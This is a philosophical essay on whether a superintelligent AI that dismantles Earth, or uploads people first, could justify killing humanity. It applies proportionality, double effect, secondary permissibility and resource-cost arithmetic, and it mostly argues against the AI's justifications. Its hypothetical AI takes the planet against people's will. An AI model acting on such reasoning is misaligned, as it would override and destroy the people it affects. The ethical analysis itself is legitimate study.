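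The upload might also live for ten thousand years. If all those years counted, even a tiny chance of revival could seem worth more than the life the teacher has now. Minerva and Sandberg notice the same problem with their own rule, because optimists about future medicine could use it to justify cryothanasia at almost any age. Philosophers disagree about whether so long a life would be good. Thomas Nagel thought death is bad whenever it comes, whereas Bernard Williams thought nobody could keep both their character and their attachment to life forever. The preservation value avoids both problems by stopping at 1, because it measures only how much of a loss preservation makes up for and doesn't count any benefit beyond that.

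### Treating identity as a probability

The 0.5 for identity is the most questionable number. The chance of somebody running the scan is also uncertain, but we could wait and see whether it happens. Waiting wouldn't tell us whether the upload was the teacher, because the upload would claim to be her either way.

One defence is that the number measures how confident we are in different theories. If psychological continuity is all that matters, the first factor is 1 and the archive is worth 0.2. If she cannot survive without her own brain, the first factor is 0 and the archive is worth nothing. Someone who thinks the two theories equally likely gets 0.1 by averaging, although neither theory gives that answer. Averaging may still be the best method for someone who has to decide about the scan without knowing which theory is right, but it treats a disagreement about what survival is as if it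 were uncertainty about a chance event.

Robert Ettinger, the founder of the cryonics movement, would have read the number differently. Andrade and Campo Redondo report that he thought identity was partly a human invention and came in degrees, so 0.5 could mean that the upload was definitely half the teacher. The calculation comes out the same, but many people would strongly prefer a certainty of surviving by half to an even chance of surviving completely, or the reverse. Parfit would object to both readings, since he thinks the upload could preserve what matters even if there is no answer to whether it is her.

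The distinction matters when an AI scans everyone. If the theory that requires the original brain is right, it is right for all eight billion people, and if one AI holds the whole archive, it may well run everybody or nobody. A preservation value of 0.1 then means a 12.5% chance that practically everyone comes back with some losses and an 87.5% chance that nobody does, rather than that about 800 million people are saved.

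The factors also affect one another. On a psychological theory of identity, low fidelity reduces both the quality of what survives and the chance that identity carries over. An AI that scans carefully is probably also more likely to run the scans. Multiplying separate guesses can therefore mislead even if each guess is sensible. A more careful estimate would start with complete scenarios, such as a considerate AI that runs everyone and an indifferent one that keeps files for research.

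### When preservation is worse than death

A running upload can suffer, unlike a scan that nobody runs. Minerva and Sandberg count the end of experience as one of the harms of death, but they make an exception for experiences that contain "mostly or only suffering". An upload's life could easily fall under that exception. Whoever controls the computer controls everything the upload sees and feels, and can restart it, copy it or refuse to let it stop. On Earth, the teacher could quit a bad job, and her life would eventually end however badly it went.

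A life worse than nothing makes the formula's last factor negative. Suppose a well-treated upload would have a life as good as the one the teacher lost, and a mistreated one would have a life nine times as bad as that life was good. A factor of nine isn't excessive, because an upload could suffer for centuries. If the chance of mistreatment is 10%, the expected quality of life is zero (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0). At 20%, it is −1, and the preservation value for the one-in-four archive falls from 0.1 to −0.1, so any promise to run more scans would make things worse.

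This may still understate the danger, because the formula discounts suffering when the scan is poor. McMahan's patient with Alzheimer's disease has reason to dread pain he will feel after losing most of his memories. If the upload is the teacher at all, its pain may matter to her just as much when a fifth of her is missing, and the damage could itself cause distress. If the upload isn't her, its suffering doesn't lower the preservation value, which measures only what happens to the original person, but the AI has still created a new person who suffers.

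The teacher could therefore reasonably want the AI to erase her scan, even if she was sure that a faithful upload would be her. Her decision would depend on who would hold the file, whether they could sell it, and whether her upload could switch itself off.

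## Whether preservation makes the harm proportionate

An AI that plans to use the schoolteacher's planet for a good purpose, and offers to upload her first, has to pass two tests. The good must be weighty enough to justify whatever harm remains after the upload. The AI must also have had no less harmful way to achieve that good by making sacrifices it ought to have made. Preservation can make the first test significantly easier to pass. The second is much harder to pass, because a superintelligence may have to give up almost nothing to leave her alive.

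### Outweighing a harm and avoiding it

In *Proportionality and Just Cause*, McMahan (2014) judges whether a defensive harm is proportionate by comparing what happens if the agent acts with what happens if the agent does nothing. He judges whether it is necessary by comparing the available means with one another. A harm can therefore be proportionate but unnecessary. Killing someone who is trying to murder you is normally proportionate, but according to *Necessity and Other-Defence*, you may not kill her if you could just as easily knock her unconscious.

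The AI isn't defending itself, but the doctrine of double effect has similar proportionality and minimisation conditions. One Catholic formulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes minimisation in its rule about the agent's will: someone who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so.

The teacher hasn't threatened anybody, so the AI needs what McMahan calls a lesser-evil justification. It has to argue that respecting her right not to be killed would have much worse consequences than infringing it. When the same person suffers the harm and gets the benefit, the harm prevented only has to be greater than the harm caused. McMahan discusses Frances Kamm's example of bombing a munitions store, which reduces the local civilians' food supply but also scares off criminals who would have killed them all.

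McMahan's test requires comparing the AI's whole plan with doing nothing. Under that plan, the teacher loses forty years on Earth and gets an upload in return. The AI can't claim the lower standard by arguing that the scan takes from her only the three weeks before construction reaches her town, because the construction is its own project. The upload reduces a harm that the AI is causing, so it can't also count as a rescue.

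### What preservation adds to the AI's case

Reducing a harm can still change whether an act is permissible. Suppose fifty billion conscious digital minds already live in orbit and will lose power forever unless the AI dismantles the Earth. Each would lose as much as a human being loses by dying. Suppose also, as an illustration, since nobody has established a figure, that a good must be ten times as great as the harm to justify killing innocent people. Killing eight billion people would then be justified only if it saved eighty billion minds. Dismantling the Earth would save fifty billion, so the AI may not do it.

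Suppose the AI uploads everyone first, with a preservation value of 0.5, so that people keep half of what they would lose by dying. The remaining harm is equivalent to four billion deaths. Saving forty billion minds would justify that harm, and the AI is saving fifty billion. If the 0.5 comes from doubt about whether an upload is the same person, the AI is risking killing everyone, but people routinely justify risky acts by their expected harm.

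Preservation also looks like the kind of sacrifice Walzer asks of agents who foresee harming bystanders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the minimisation condition to regret, because someone who is sorry to cause a harm will be inclined to avoid or limit it. An AI that builds eight billion good scanners and keeps the uploads running has used resources to help people it could have ignored.

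But making one sacrifice doesn't by itself justify the harm that remains. If a bomber crew flies a little lower and still destroys a village it could have spared by flying lower again, it has to explain why the second descent was too much to ask. Leaving people alive is the AI's equivalent of the second descent, so we need to know what the AI would have to give up to do it.

### The price of leaving people alive

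Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research gives the figures that people in this debate usually argue about. He roughly guesses that an AI sparing the Earth would probably give up less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth, or even less, and he places keeping them physically alive in shelters between the two. The fractions are this small because a superintelligence could spread to other galaxies, and the Earth is a very small part of everything it could reach.

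For the AI, the main drawback of keeping people physically alive is that it would delay industrial expansion. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Any delay causes a permanent loss because the universe is expanding and some galaxies pass out of reach every year. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts this loss at about one part in five billion a year, so a month's delay would lose about one part in sixty billion.

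Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, calculates that an AI surrounding the sun with solar collectors would give up about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the sun's output by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault wouldn't pay merely because he could afford to, and Yudkowsky argues that an AI indifferent to people wouldn't give up the sunlight either. He also calculates that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's biological body alive if an AI wanted to do that.

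Yudkowsky is arguing against people who expect mercy from an indifferent AI, and his argument works against them. But the same figures count against an AI that claims to care about people. It can't say that it has no interest in the teacher's survival, because its case for taking the planet depends on having taken her interests seriously.

In online debates about AI risk, some people go further and argue that an AI's preference for keeping brain scans, even if very weak, should be enough for it to keep people physically alive. They reason that both options would take very few of the AI's resources, and that people would strongly prefer to stay alive. This is a claim about which options an agent would choose, so it can be tested with a little algebra.

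### When an AI would upload people but not spare the Earth

Let *b* be the preservation value of uploading everyone. Let *w* be the largest share of its reachable resources that the AI would give up to save everyone completely. Treat Greenblatt's guesses as exact, so that sparing the Earth costs 10<sup>−9</sup> and uploading everyone costs 10<sup>−12</sup>. In the AI's own estimation, its options are then worth:

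- **Doing neither:** 0
- **Uploading everyone:** *bw* − 10<sup>−12</sup>
- **Sparing the Earth:** *w* − 10<sup>−9</sup>

Uploading is better than doing neither if *bw* > 10<sup>−12</sup>, so *w* must exceed 10<sup>−12</sup>/*b*. It is better than sparing the Earth if *bw* − 10<sup>−12</sup> > *w* − 10<sup>−9</sup>. This is equivalent to *w*(1 − *b*) < 10<sup>−9</sup> − 10<sup>−12</sup>, so *w* must be below about 10<sup>−9</sup>/(1 − *b*).

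| Preservation value (*b*) | Values of *w* for which the AI uploads people but takes the Earth |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 (the AI runs each upload for a week) | None |
| 0.1 (a stored scan has a one-in-four chance of being run) | 10<sup>−11</sup> to 1.1 × 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| 0.9 | 1.1 × 10<sup>−12</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| 1 | Anything above 10<sup>−12</sup> |

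The two limits meet when *b* equals what the AI gives up to upload people divided by what it gives up to spare the Earth, which is 0.001. When *b* is lower, any AI that cared enough to upload people would do better by its own standards to spare the Earth. Concern for people therefore can't explain why an AI would build an archive that nobody will ever run.

The forum argument is therefore correct for nearly worthless forms of preservation but too strong for good ones. At *b* = 0.5, an AI could upload people but refuse to spare the Earth, without inconsistency, over a thousandfold range of *w*. The weight *w* only limits the share of its resources the AI will give up for people, so an AI that cares a billionth as much about people as about everything else may use less than a billionth of its resources on them. If *w* is 10<sup>−10</sup>, the AI spends a trillionth of its resources on uploads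 and keeps the rest.

That makes the AI's choice consistent, but it doesn't show much concern for people. If everything the AI could ever reach were worth a trillion dollars, sparing the Earth would cost $1,000 and uploading everyone would cost $1. An AI that chose uploads at *b* = 0.5 would be willing to pay more than $2, but less than $2,000, to save eight billion people completely. Even $2,000 is only a forty-thousandth of a cent per person. A dam builder who valued the villagers at that rate couldn't claim to have made the sacrifice Walzer requires.

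Shelters make uploading even harder to defend. Suppose a shelter sets back the AI's other goals by 10<sup>−10</sup> and saves 0.9 of what people would otherwise lose, since they would keep their bodies and families but not the planet. The AI would then choose uploads with a value of 0.5 over shelters only if *w* were below about 2.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, an eighth of the previous limit.

An optimist about uploading can reply that *b* is 1, so there is no reason to choose an option that uses more resources. That follows only if the optimist is nearly certain about every factor that goes into *b*.

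### How timing changes the cost

Greenblatt's fractions are shares of what an AI will eventually control. An AI that has just taken over may control nothing except the Earth, so leaving the planet alone could mean giving up almost everything it has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether an agent has minimised harm depends on its circumstances and options at the time. An AI at this early stage might argue on this basis that it has nowhere else to build.

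If true, that would be a serious excuse, but only for taking what the AI needed to get started, which is much less than a planet. Once it had factories on Mercury or the asteroids, the Earth's material would be a small and shrinking part of its supplies, while the harm to people would be as great as ever. An AI that cared about them would therefore have reason to use the Earth sparingly at first and reconsider later, when it would probably no longer need the planet.

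Scanning also takes time. At Ord's rate, a delay of about 44 hours would lose the AI a trillionth of its reachable resources. If construction had to wait for the scanning, the AI would need to scan about 50,000 brains a second to finish within that time. It could avoid the wait by starting to build somewhere else, but then it would have less need to take the Earth.

The delay from sparing people might also be much shorter than a month. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought MIRI-style views, which the commenter found implausible, suggested a delay of hours or days. With a one-day delay, the AI would lose only half a trillionth of its resources, less than Greenblatt's figure for uploads. The commenter also doubted that people would be much of a threat, estimating that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it below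 one in a billion by using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

In one of two situations Greenblatt mentions where sparing people might require a much larger sacrifice, the AI is impatient, so a month's delay now matters to it far more than one part in a million. Impatience could explain what such an AI does, but it is a weak excuse. Walzer asks agents to give up some of the benefit they want, and waiting a month for it is an obvious way to do that.

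The other situation is an industrial race. If several AIs are competing for material and can't coordinate, any AI that spares the Earth may lose a large share of its resources to rivals, and the rivals may take the Earth anyway, which would change the comparison with doing nothing. In another of Kamm's cases, one army kills soldiers whom a third country would otherwise have killed soon afterwards. McMahan argues that the killing doesn't harm the soldiers in the sense relevant to proportionality if it is no worse for them than what would have happened otherwise. An AI that uploads the teacher the day before a rival dismantles her town might benefit her.

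Every AI in the race could say the same about the others, though. *Necessity and Other-Defence* addresses a similar problem in self-defence. Suppose one defender can stop an attack by inflicting five or ten units of harm, and another can stop it by inflicting only three. If we consider only the first defender, five units are permissible. But the paper argues that if the second is able and willing to act, only three are, because the rule is meant to limit what the victim of the defensive force suffers. By analogy, AIs that could agree to build elsewhere shouldn't each plead that the others left them no choice. The paper does allow a defender who can't know whether anyone else will step in to act on the evidence available. An AI that had tried and failed to reach an agreement would have a better excuse than one that had never tried.

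### The total view and 10<sup>58</sup> possible lives

On the total view, giving up a billionth is an enormous loss, although it has looked trivial so far. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates how much computing a mature civilisation could do with the matter and energy within its reach. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, gives a figure of at least 10<sup>85</sup> operations, enough to emulate 10<sup>58</sup> human lives. *Nick Bostrom: how big is the cosmic endowment?* reproduces the passage, in which probes spread from star to star and surround the stars with solar collectors. The estimate assumes that the observable universe contains no other civilisations.

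If resources convert evenly into lives, then:

- Sparing the Earth, at a billionth, costs up to 10<sup>49</sup> lives.
- Uploading everyone, at a trillionth, costs 10<sup>46</sup> lives.

Either way, the AI would be preserving about 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> people. If it counted each possible life equally with the teacher's, it would give up at most 8 × 10<sup>9</sup>/10<sup>58</sup> of its resources to save everyone, so *w* would be about 10<sup>−48</sup>, which is 36 orders of magnitude smaller than the share that uploading needs. Someone discussing the passage suggested dividing Bostrom's estimate by a thousand to allow for alien civilisations, but uploading would still use resources that could support 10<sup>43</sup> lives.

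Running eight billion uploaded human lives would take only eight billion of the 10<sup>58</sup>, so nearly all of the trillionth must come from other losses, such as delay. But the AI couldn't justify any delay either, because at Ord's rate, waiting one nanosecond would lose about 6 × 10<sup>31</sup> lives.

Free scanning wouldn't make the teacher safe either. Bostrom considers an AI that follows hedonistic utilitarianism, a version of the total view on which only pleasure and suffering matter. It might convert everything it could reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Simulating existing human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so Bostrom concludes that everyone would probably die.

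On this view, the harm is proportionate even if no one is preserved, and preserving people is a waste. Someone who believes the total view may accept that. Most other people will see an argument that permits killing everyone to save a nanosecond as evidence against counting possible lives this way.

### Whether lives that never begin can justify killing

Some goods don't help to justify killing people. McMahan mentions Thomas Hurka's examples of the exhilaration that soldiers may feel in combat and the great art that a war may inspire. Neither makes killing bystanders more acceptable. McMahan still allows a wide range of goods to count. He thinks that large economic benefits to some people can outweigh economic harms to others, even if the losers get no compensation. So the value of the new minds isn't enough to settle the question. We also need to know whether creating them is the kind of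 good that can help to justify killing.

A lesser-evil justification normally depends on preventing far greater harm to other people who also have a right not to suffer it. On McMahan's account of harm, leaving the Earth alone wouldn't harm the new minds, because they would never exist. Their lives would be what he calls pure benefits, not harms prevented. He thinks pure benefits count for something, at least when they go to the person who bears the harm. Saving a life is mainly a way of letting someone go on having them. But he suspects that they may count for less than preventing harm, and here none of them go to the teacher.

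Possible people may matter morally. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss the slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Taken strictly, the slogan implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, because what we do now will affect who is born. Most people reject that implication. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a weaker view, which gives existing people extra weight but still counts possible people, may have wider appeal.

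Yet a reason to create happy people might not justify killing in order to create them. A couple may have good reason to have children who would enjoy their lives, but they may not kill a neighbour to get a bigger house, even if they would then have ten children. If the same is true of the people an AI could create, the AI has a reason to build on Mercury but no justification for taking the Earth.

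Preservation can affect whether the harm is proportionate only if possible lives have some intermediate weight, or if the AI wants the planet for the sake of minds that already exist. If possible lives count as much as existing ones, the harm is proportionate even without preservation. If possible lives can't justify killing at all, the AI has lost the main good that was supposed to outweigh the harm, and reducing the harm doesn't replace that good.

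Giving living people extra weight doesn't produce a stable middle position. At *b* = 0.5, uploading everyone saves the equivalent of four billion lives, so each living person would have to count for about 2.5 × 10<sup>36</sup> possible people before the AI should give up a trillionth to do it. An AI that counted the teacher as a trillion possible people would still refuse to scan her. A view that protects her has to limit how far lives can add up, or rule out possible lives as a justification for this kind of harm.

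Shulman and Bostrom point out that the person-affecting objection no longer applies once the new minds exist. If those minds get far more wellbeing from resources than humans do, then under a simple form of utilitarianism, humans should hand over everything and, once no longer useful, let themselves perish. So an AI could first build a trillion minds on the Moon, then announce that they needed the Earth. Those minds would have real interests, and it would be wrong to dismiss them because of where they came from. But the AI would have created the need itself, knowing whose home it would have to take. Likewise, the situation of the fifty billion minds in orbit looks much less like an emergency if the AI put them there recently.

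### A reserve for humans

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes a compromise in which the AI turns almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but leaves a small preserve for people, such as the Milky Way. About a hundred billion other galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure, so Bostrom reckons the result would be nearly as good in fractional terms. By galaxy count, the preserve would be about 10<sup>−11</sup> of the whole. That is less than Greenblatt's ceiling for sparing the Earth, which allows for delay, and people would have a galaxy for billions of years instead of one planet.

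Bostrom discusses the preserve assuming that hedonistic utilitarianism is true. He grants that anyone who chooses it then prefers something else to doing what is morally permissible, but he thinks the choice is consistent with giving morality great weight. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the distant galaxies will contain the same hedonium whichever option Bostrom chooses, so they can't make the preserve any less wrong. The choice affects only the Milky Way, where perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> beings would thrive in place of 10<sup>45</sup> happier ones. Häggström compares defending the preserve as a small fraction of the universe to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. He nevertheless shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

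If every missing life is a loss that counts morally, Häggström is right, because 10^45 lives remain important however many more there are elsewhere. But fractions are a sensible measure of how much we are asking an agent to give up. We can ask a rich developer to spend $77 to avoid flooding a house because the developer will hardly notice it. Which measure applies depends on whether the absence of possible lives counts as a moral loss. If their absence wrongs nobody and can't justify a killing, the AI is like the developer, and the billionth of its project that we ask it to give up is a tiny part.

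An AI unsure about that question might still want a reserve. Shulman and Bostrom consider dividing the future's resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", minds that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. On the total view, the third option is about 99.99% as good as the second. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90% as good as the first, because 0.01% of the future's resources would still make people astronomically rich.

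The argument doesn't persuade everyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously. An AI that multiplied each theory's stakes by its probability would follow the total view even if it thought that view unlikely, because a one per cent chance of losing 10<sup>49</sup> lives is an expected loss of 10<sup>47</sup> lives. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some ways of handling uncertainty have this result, but they find it more plausible to set something aside for existing people, even if spending everything on the new minds would probably be better.

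A share of 0.01% is 100,000 times Greenblatt's ceiling for sparing the Earth. If the AI were willing to give up that much to save everyone (*w* = 10<sup>−4</sup>), it would choose uploading over sparing the planet only if the preservation value were above 0.99999.

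## Whether scanning turns a side effect into intended harm

If an AI builds over the schoolteacher's town and she dies because nothing grows there any more, it can at least argue that her death was a side effect, since the factories would have run just as well if she had lived. If it destructively scans her first, it takes her brain apart on purpose. Even if the AI means the scan to help her, it now looks less like the tactical bomber and more like the terror bomber.

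This leads to an odd result on the strict version of the doctrine of double effect, which never permits killing an innocent person as a means. If the scan kills, an AI following the strict version could let its construction kill eight billion people for a weighty enough reason, but it couldn't scan one of them, even someone who would have liked to leave an upload behind. Anyone who wants to avoid this result has to show either that the AI doesn't intend the death or that intending it is sometimes acceptable.

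### Intending the dissection without intending the death

The AI could say that it wanted only the information in the teacher's brain and did not need her to die. Its plan would have worked equally well if she had survived the scan unharmed.

McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, recounts the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's point that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to look dead until the enemy surrenders. The plan would still succeed if they were hiding in deep shelters without their government's knowledge. So if agents intend only what their plans strictly require, the terror bomber doesn't intend to kill anyone. Very few plans strictly require a death, so on this view the doctrine would condemn almost nothing.

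A natural reply, which Philippa Foot suggested, is that some harms are so close to what the agent intends that we should treat them as intended too. The AI intends to cut a brain into thousands of slices, and no brain survives that. The harm is even closer to what the agent intends than in the bomber's case, since people sometimes survive an air raid.

The closeness problem is how to decide when a harm is so close to what someone intends that it counts as intended too. McMahan imagines someone whose only defence against a murderous attacker is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas think the defender can intend only to stop the attacker, while knowing that the flames will kill. But if death is close enough to bombing people to count as intended, it seems close enough to burning them as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has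 emerged.

We can't simply rely on our sense of what the AI meant to do, either. Joshua Knobe's research found that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. Someone might say that a person who turns a trolley onto a worker to spare a rare wildflower intends the worker's death, but that a person who does so to save five people doesn't, even though the death helps neither of them achieve their goal. Likewise, people who think the AI has no right to take the planet may say it meant to kill everyone, whether or not it scanned them.

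### Quinn's distinction between direct and indirect agency

Warren Quinn tried to defend the doctrine of double effect without settling how closely a harm must be tied to what the agent intends before it counts as intended. In what he calls direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and this contributes to their harm. In indirect agency, the agent either intends nothing for the victims or intends something that doesn't contribute to their harm. The terror bomber intends the explosions to hit the civilians, which makes the bombing direct even if the plan doesn't strictly require their deaths. Quinn allows some harmful direct agency, but he thinks it needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency.

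| What the AI does | What it intends for the teacher | Kind of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Builds over her town | Nothing | Indirect |
| Scans her harmlessly, then builds over her town | A scan that doesn't hurt her | Indirect |
| Destructively scans her to sell or study the data | A procedure that destroys her brain, for the AI's benefit | Direct |
| Destructively scans her so that her upload can live | The same procedure, for her benefit | Direct |

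The distinction gives a considerate AI another reason to prefer a non-destructive scanner, even if the teacher will die three weeks later when construction reaches her. But it also puts an AI that scans her to sell the data in the same category as one that scans her for her own good.

McMahan thinks Quinn's test is too broad for a different reason. A court that summons someone for jury duty deliberately involves them in something that takes away some of their liberty, and nobody thinks this is suspect. Quinn excludes such cases by applying the doctrine only to acts that would violate a right whatever the agent intended. McMahan replies that this restriction also excludes acts the doctrine should cover. Suppose you ask your rich uncle to roll up your car windows in a storm, hoping that lightning will kill him and you will inherit. The request violates no right, but your intention makes it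 much worse than the same request made innocently.

McMahan's revised test depends largely on what the agent believes. An act counts as direct agency if the agent intends an effect on someone that is bad for them. It also counts if the agent believes the intended effect is bad for them under another description, or is enough to cause serious harm or make it highly probable. The terror bomber's act counts as direct agency because he believes that bombs landing on civilians will kill or injure them.

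For scanning, the test's result depends on what the AI believes about personal identity. An AI that thinks the scan kills is clearly engaged in direct agency. So is one that considers death and survival equally likely, since a 50% chance of killing someone is a high probability of serious harm. But an AI that is certain the teacher survives as her upload may not be engaged in direct agency, even if it is wrong and everyone it scans dies.

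We judge a doctor who gives a patient poison by mistake less harshly than a poisoner, but we also expect doctors to check what is in the bottle. Many philosophers consider uploading death, so an AI would need a very good argument to justify being certain that people survive it.

### Comparing the scan to surgery

A caring AI could compare itself to a surgeon who amputates a limb to save a life, or to a parent who throws a child out of a burning building because the fall is less dangerous than the fire. Both deliberately harm or endanger the person they are trying to help.

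Some defenders of double effect say that a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation foresees the risk of death without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the surgeon does intend to impose a risk, because the point of operating is to replace a large risk with a smaller one. This is direct agency on Quinn's definition. So if the operation is permissible, that can't be because its dangers are a side effect. A better explanation is that the patient is the one who stands to gain, whereas the terror bomber attacks civilians for somebody else's purposes.

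The teacher gains only if the scan leaves her better off than construction would. If uploading preserves her, the comparison with surgery works, since she loses her body but keeps her life. But if the upload is someone else, the AI has killed her three weeks early to create another person, and no surgeon could justify killing a patient by producing a healthy lookalike. The comparison also fails if the AI archives her and never runs the scan.

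The surgeon usually hasn't caused the disease, either. Suppose a surgeon poisons a patient's leg to get the patient's house, then offers to amputate. The surgeon should operate, since otherwise the patient will die, but even a perfect operation wouldn't excuse the poisoning. The AI is in much the same position if it had no right to take the planet. If it did have that right, the scan might be an acceptable substitute for something worse.

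### Turn, Hurl and TurnHurl

Frances Kamm's idea of secondary permissibility is about substitutes of this kind. Pummer (2022), in *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility*, explains it with three cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five strangers:

- **Turn.** You can turn the trolley onto a bystander, which saves the five and kills the bystander.
- **Hurl.** You can hurl the bystander at the trolley, which saves the five and leaves the bystander permanently paralysed from the waist down.
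- **TurnHurl.** You can do either.

Most people think you may turn the trolley in Turn, where the death is a side effect, but may not hurl the bystander in Hurl, where you would use a person to stop a trolley. In TurnHurl, both judgements reverse, so hurling is permissible and turning isn't.

Turning becomes wrong because a less harmful option is available. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, gives a similar example: you might be allowed to kill a murderer if that were the only way to stop the murder, but not if you could stop it by shooting the murderer in the leg. It is harder to see why hurling becomes permissible, since you are still using the bystander. Kamm answers that hurling replaces something you could permissibly have done and leaves the bystander better off.

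The AI's options correspond roughly to these cases:

| Trolley case | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Turn | Repurpose the Earth, with people dying as a side effect |
| Hurl | Leave the Earth alone, but destructively scan people because it needs data from their brains to save others |
| TurnHurl | Repurpose the Earth either with or without scanning people first |

Kamm's principle offers a way to justify the scan in the last case even if the scan would be wrong by itself. The match isn't exact, because hurling the bystander replaces turning the trolley, while the AI still builds on people's planet when it scans them. The bystander's body also stops the trolley, but the teacher's brain does nothing for the factories. Scanning is more like turning the trolley towards a bystander whose foot is stuck in the side track, then cutting off the foot to pull the bystander clear. That is easier to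 accept than hurling, because you cut off the foot only for the bystander's sake. Anyone who accepts the principle for hurling therefore has little reason to reject it for scanning, provided the scan leaves people better off.

The teacher loses only three weeks to the scan, so this requirement isn't demanding in her case. An archive with a one-in-four chance of being run easily meets it, but an upload that the AI runs for only a week doesn't. If she can't survive without her own brain, the preservation value is zero, and the principle can't justify scanning her.

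### Whether the person has to agree

Pummer thinks that doing the bystander less harm isn't enough to make hurling permissible. The bystander also has to give contrastive consent, that is, agree to one thing rather than another without agreeing to either. If a householder says "Don't come in, but if you do, take your shoes off", a visitor who takes their shoes off and walks in still has no permission to be there, so the householder can complain that they came in, but not that they did so without shoes.

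A bystander can likewise refuse to be harmed at all but say that hurling would be better than turning. On Pummer's account, this makes hurling permissible in TurnHurl. If the bystander refuses to say this, hurling remains wrong because the bystander can still complain about being used. Turning the trolley is then permissible again, even though it does more harm.

Suppose for now that the AI is permitted to take the planet. The teacher tells it to leave the Earth alone, but to scan her if it won't. Her brother refuses the scan even as the lesser harm, because he thinks an upload would be someone else and would rather spend his last three weeks at home. On Pummer's account, the AI may scan the teacher but not her brother, though it may still go ahead with construction that kills him.

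Pummer makes an exception when the person would have a duty to choose the less harmful option. Suppose ten people are in danger, and you can save them either by turning the trolley onto A and B, killing both, or by hurling only A, who would be paralysed. You may hurl A even if A objects, because A would have a duty to spare B when doing so leaves A no worse off. The brother has no such duty, since scanning him saves nobody else.

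Graham (2023), in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, replies that people don't normally give this kind of consent and don't need to. If you know that the bystander would rather be paralysed than killed, you may hurl them without waiting for them to say so, and you may also hurl them if they don't care which happens. Graham thinks it matters, at most, that the bystander doesn't prefer the trolley. Even that preference wouldn't permit you to turn the trolley and kill them if hurling would only break their arm.

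Graham also challenges the assumption behind Pummer's account, that using someone is worse in itself than harming them as a side effect. In Graham's example, you can press one of two buttons. Either is certain to save the five, almost certainly by stopping the trolley. The first has a tiny chance of instead saving them by turning the trolley onto A, killing A. The second has the same tiny chance of instead saving them by hurling B at the trolley, paralysing B. Surely you should press the second. But if paralysing someone as a means were worse than killing someone as a side effect, you should press the first. Graham suggests that some causal routes to saving people are permissible and others are not, but that not every harmful use of a person is worse than a harmful side effect.

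The buttons example is a good argument against the idea that using a person adds an extra quantity of wrongness. It is a less convincing reason not to ask people, because nobody in the example has said how they would prefer to be harmed. Whether the AI has to ask matters for the billions of people who have no opinion about uploading. If the AI may take the planet, Graham's view allows it to scan them as long as they don't prefer the alternative. Pummer's view requires it to ask anyone who can answer, which is presumably feasible for an AI that can scan eight billion brains.

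Both philosophers give the brother some protection, but an AI that was confident about uploading might invoke Graham's exception for the broken arm and argue that the brother is choosing death over a minor injury. That would be unfair to him, because everyone agrees that a person with a broken arm is alive, whereas he and many philosophers think the scan would kill him.

### Objections to substitutive harm

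Schwartz (2016), in *Against Substitutive Harm*, rejects Kamm's principle itself. He holds that the victims are worse off than they would otherwise permissibly have been. He sees no moral difference between harming people as a substitute and ordinary harming as a means, which Kamm's principle is supposed to leave forbidden.

TurnHurl itself gives some reason for doubt. Your justification for hurling the bystander is that you could have turned the trolley. But most people think turning is wrong once hurling is available, so you are comparing what you did with something you weren't allowed to do. A supporter of Kamm can answer that turning is wrong only because hurling is better for the bystander, and that saving five lives would otherwise justify turning. This seems a fair answer in the trolley case, but it doesn't help the AI if taking the planet is wrong for some other reason.

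Øverland (2016), in *Why Kamm's Principle of Secondary Permissibility Cannot Save the Doctrine of Double Effect*, objects to a version of the principle that concerns numbers. The doctrine can permit killing a group of people as a side effect while forbidding killing fewer of them intentionally. Its defenders use Kamm's principle to avoid this awkward result, arguing that if you may kill the larger number unintentionally, you may instead kill some of them intentionally. Øverland argues that this permits killings that go against the spirit of the doctrine.

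Suppose a good enough purpose justified repurposing the Earth at the cost of eight billion unintended deaths. On the version about numbers, the AI could instead kill four billion people for useful brain tissue, as long as it left the other four billion alone. Fewer people would die, but the AI would be harvesting half of humanity, which is the sort of thing people want double effect to rule out. Kamm's original wording is safer because it requires the substitute to be in the best interests of the person it harms, and being harvested doesn't benefit the four billion who die. Her wording could still permit a scan that the teacher survives.

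### When the worse option is also wrong

Even if these objections fail, Kamm's principle only lets an agent replace one permissible harm with a smaller one. Pummer illustrates this with a killer who has no good reason to harm someone but is deciding whether to freeze or burn them. The victim says, "Don't kill me, but if you're gonna kill me, freeze me." The killer must now freeze the victim rather than burn them, but freezing them is still murder.

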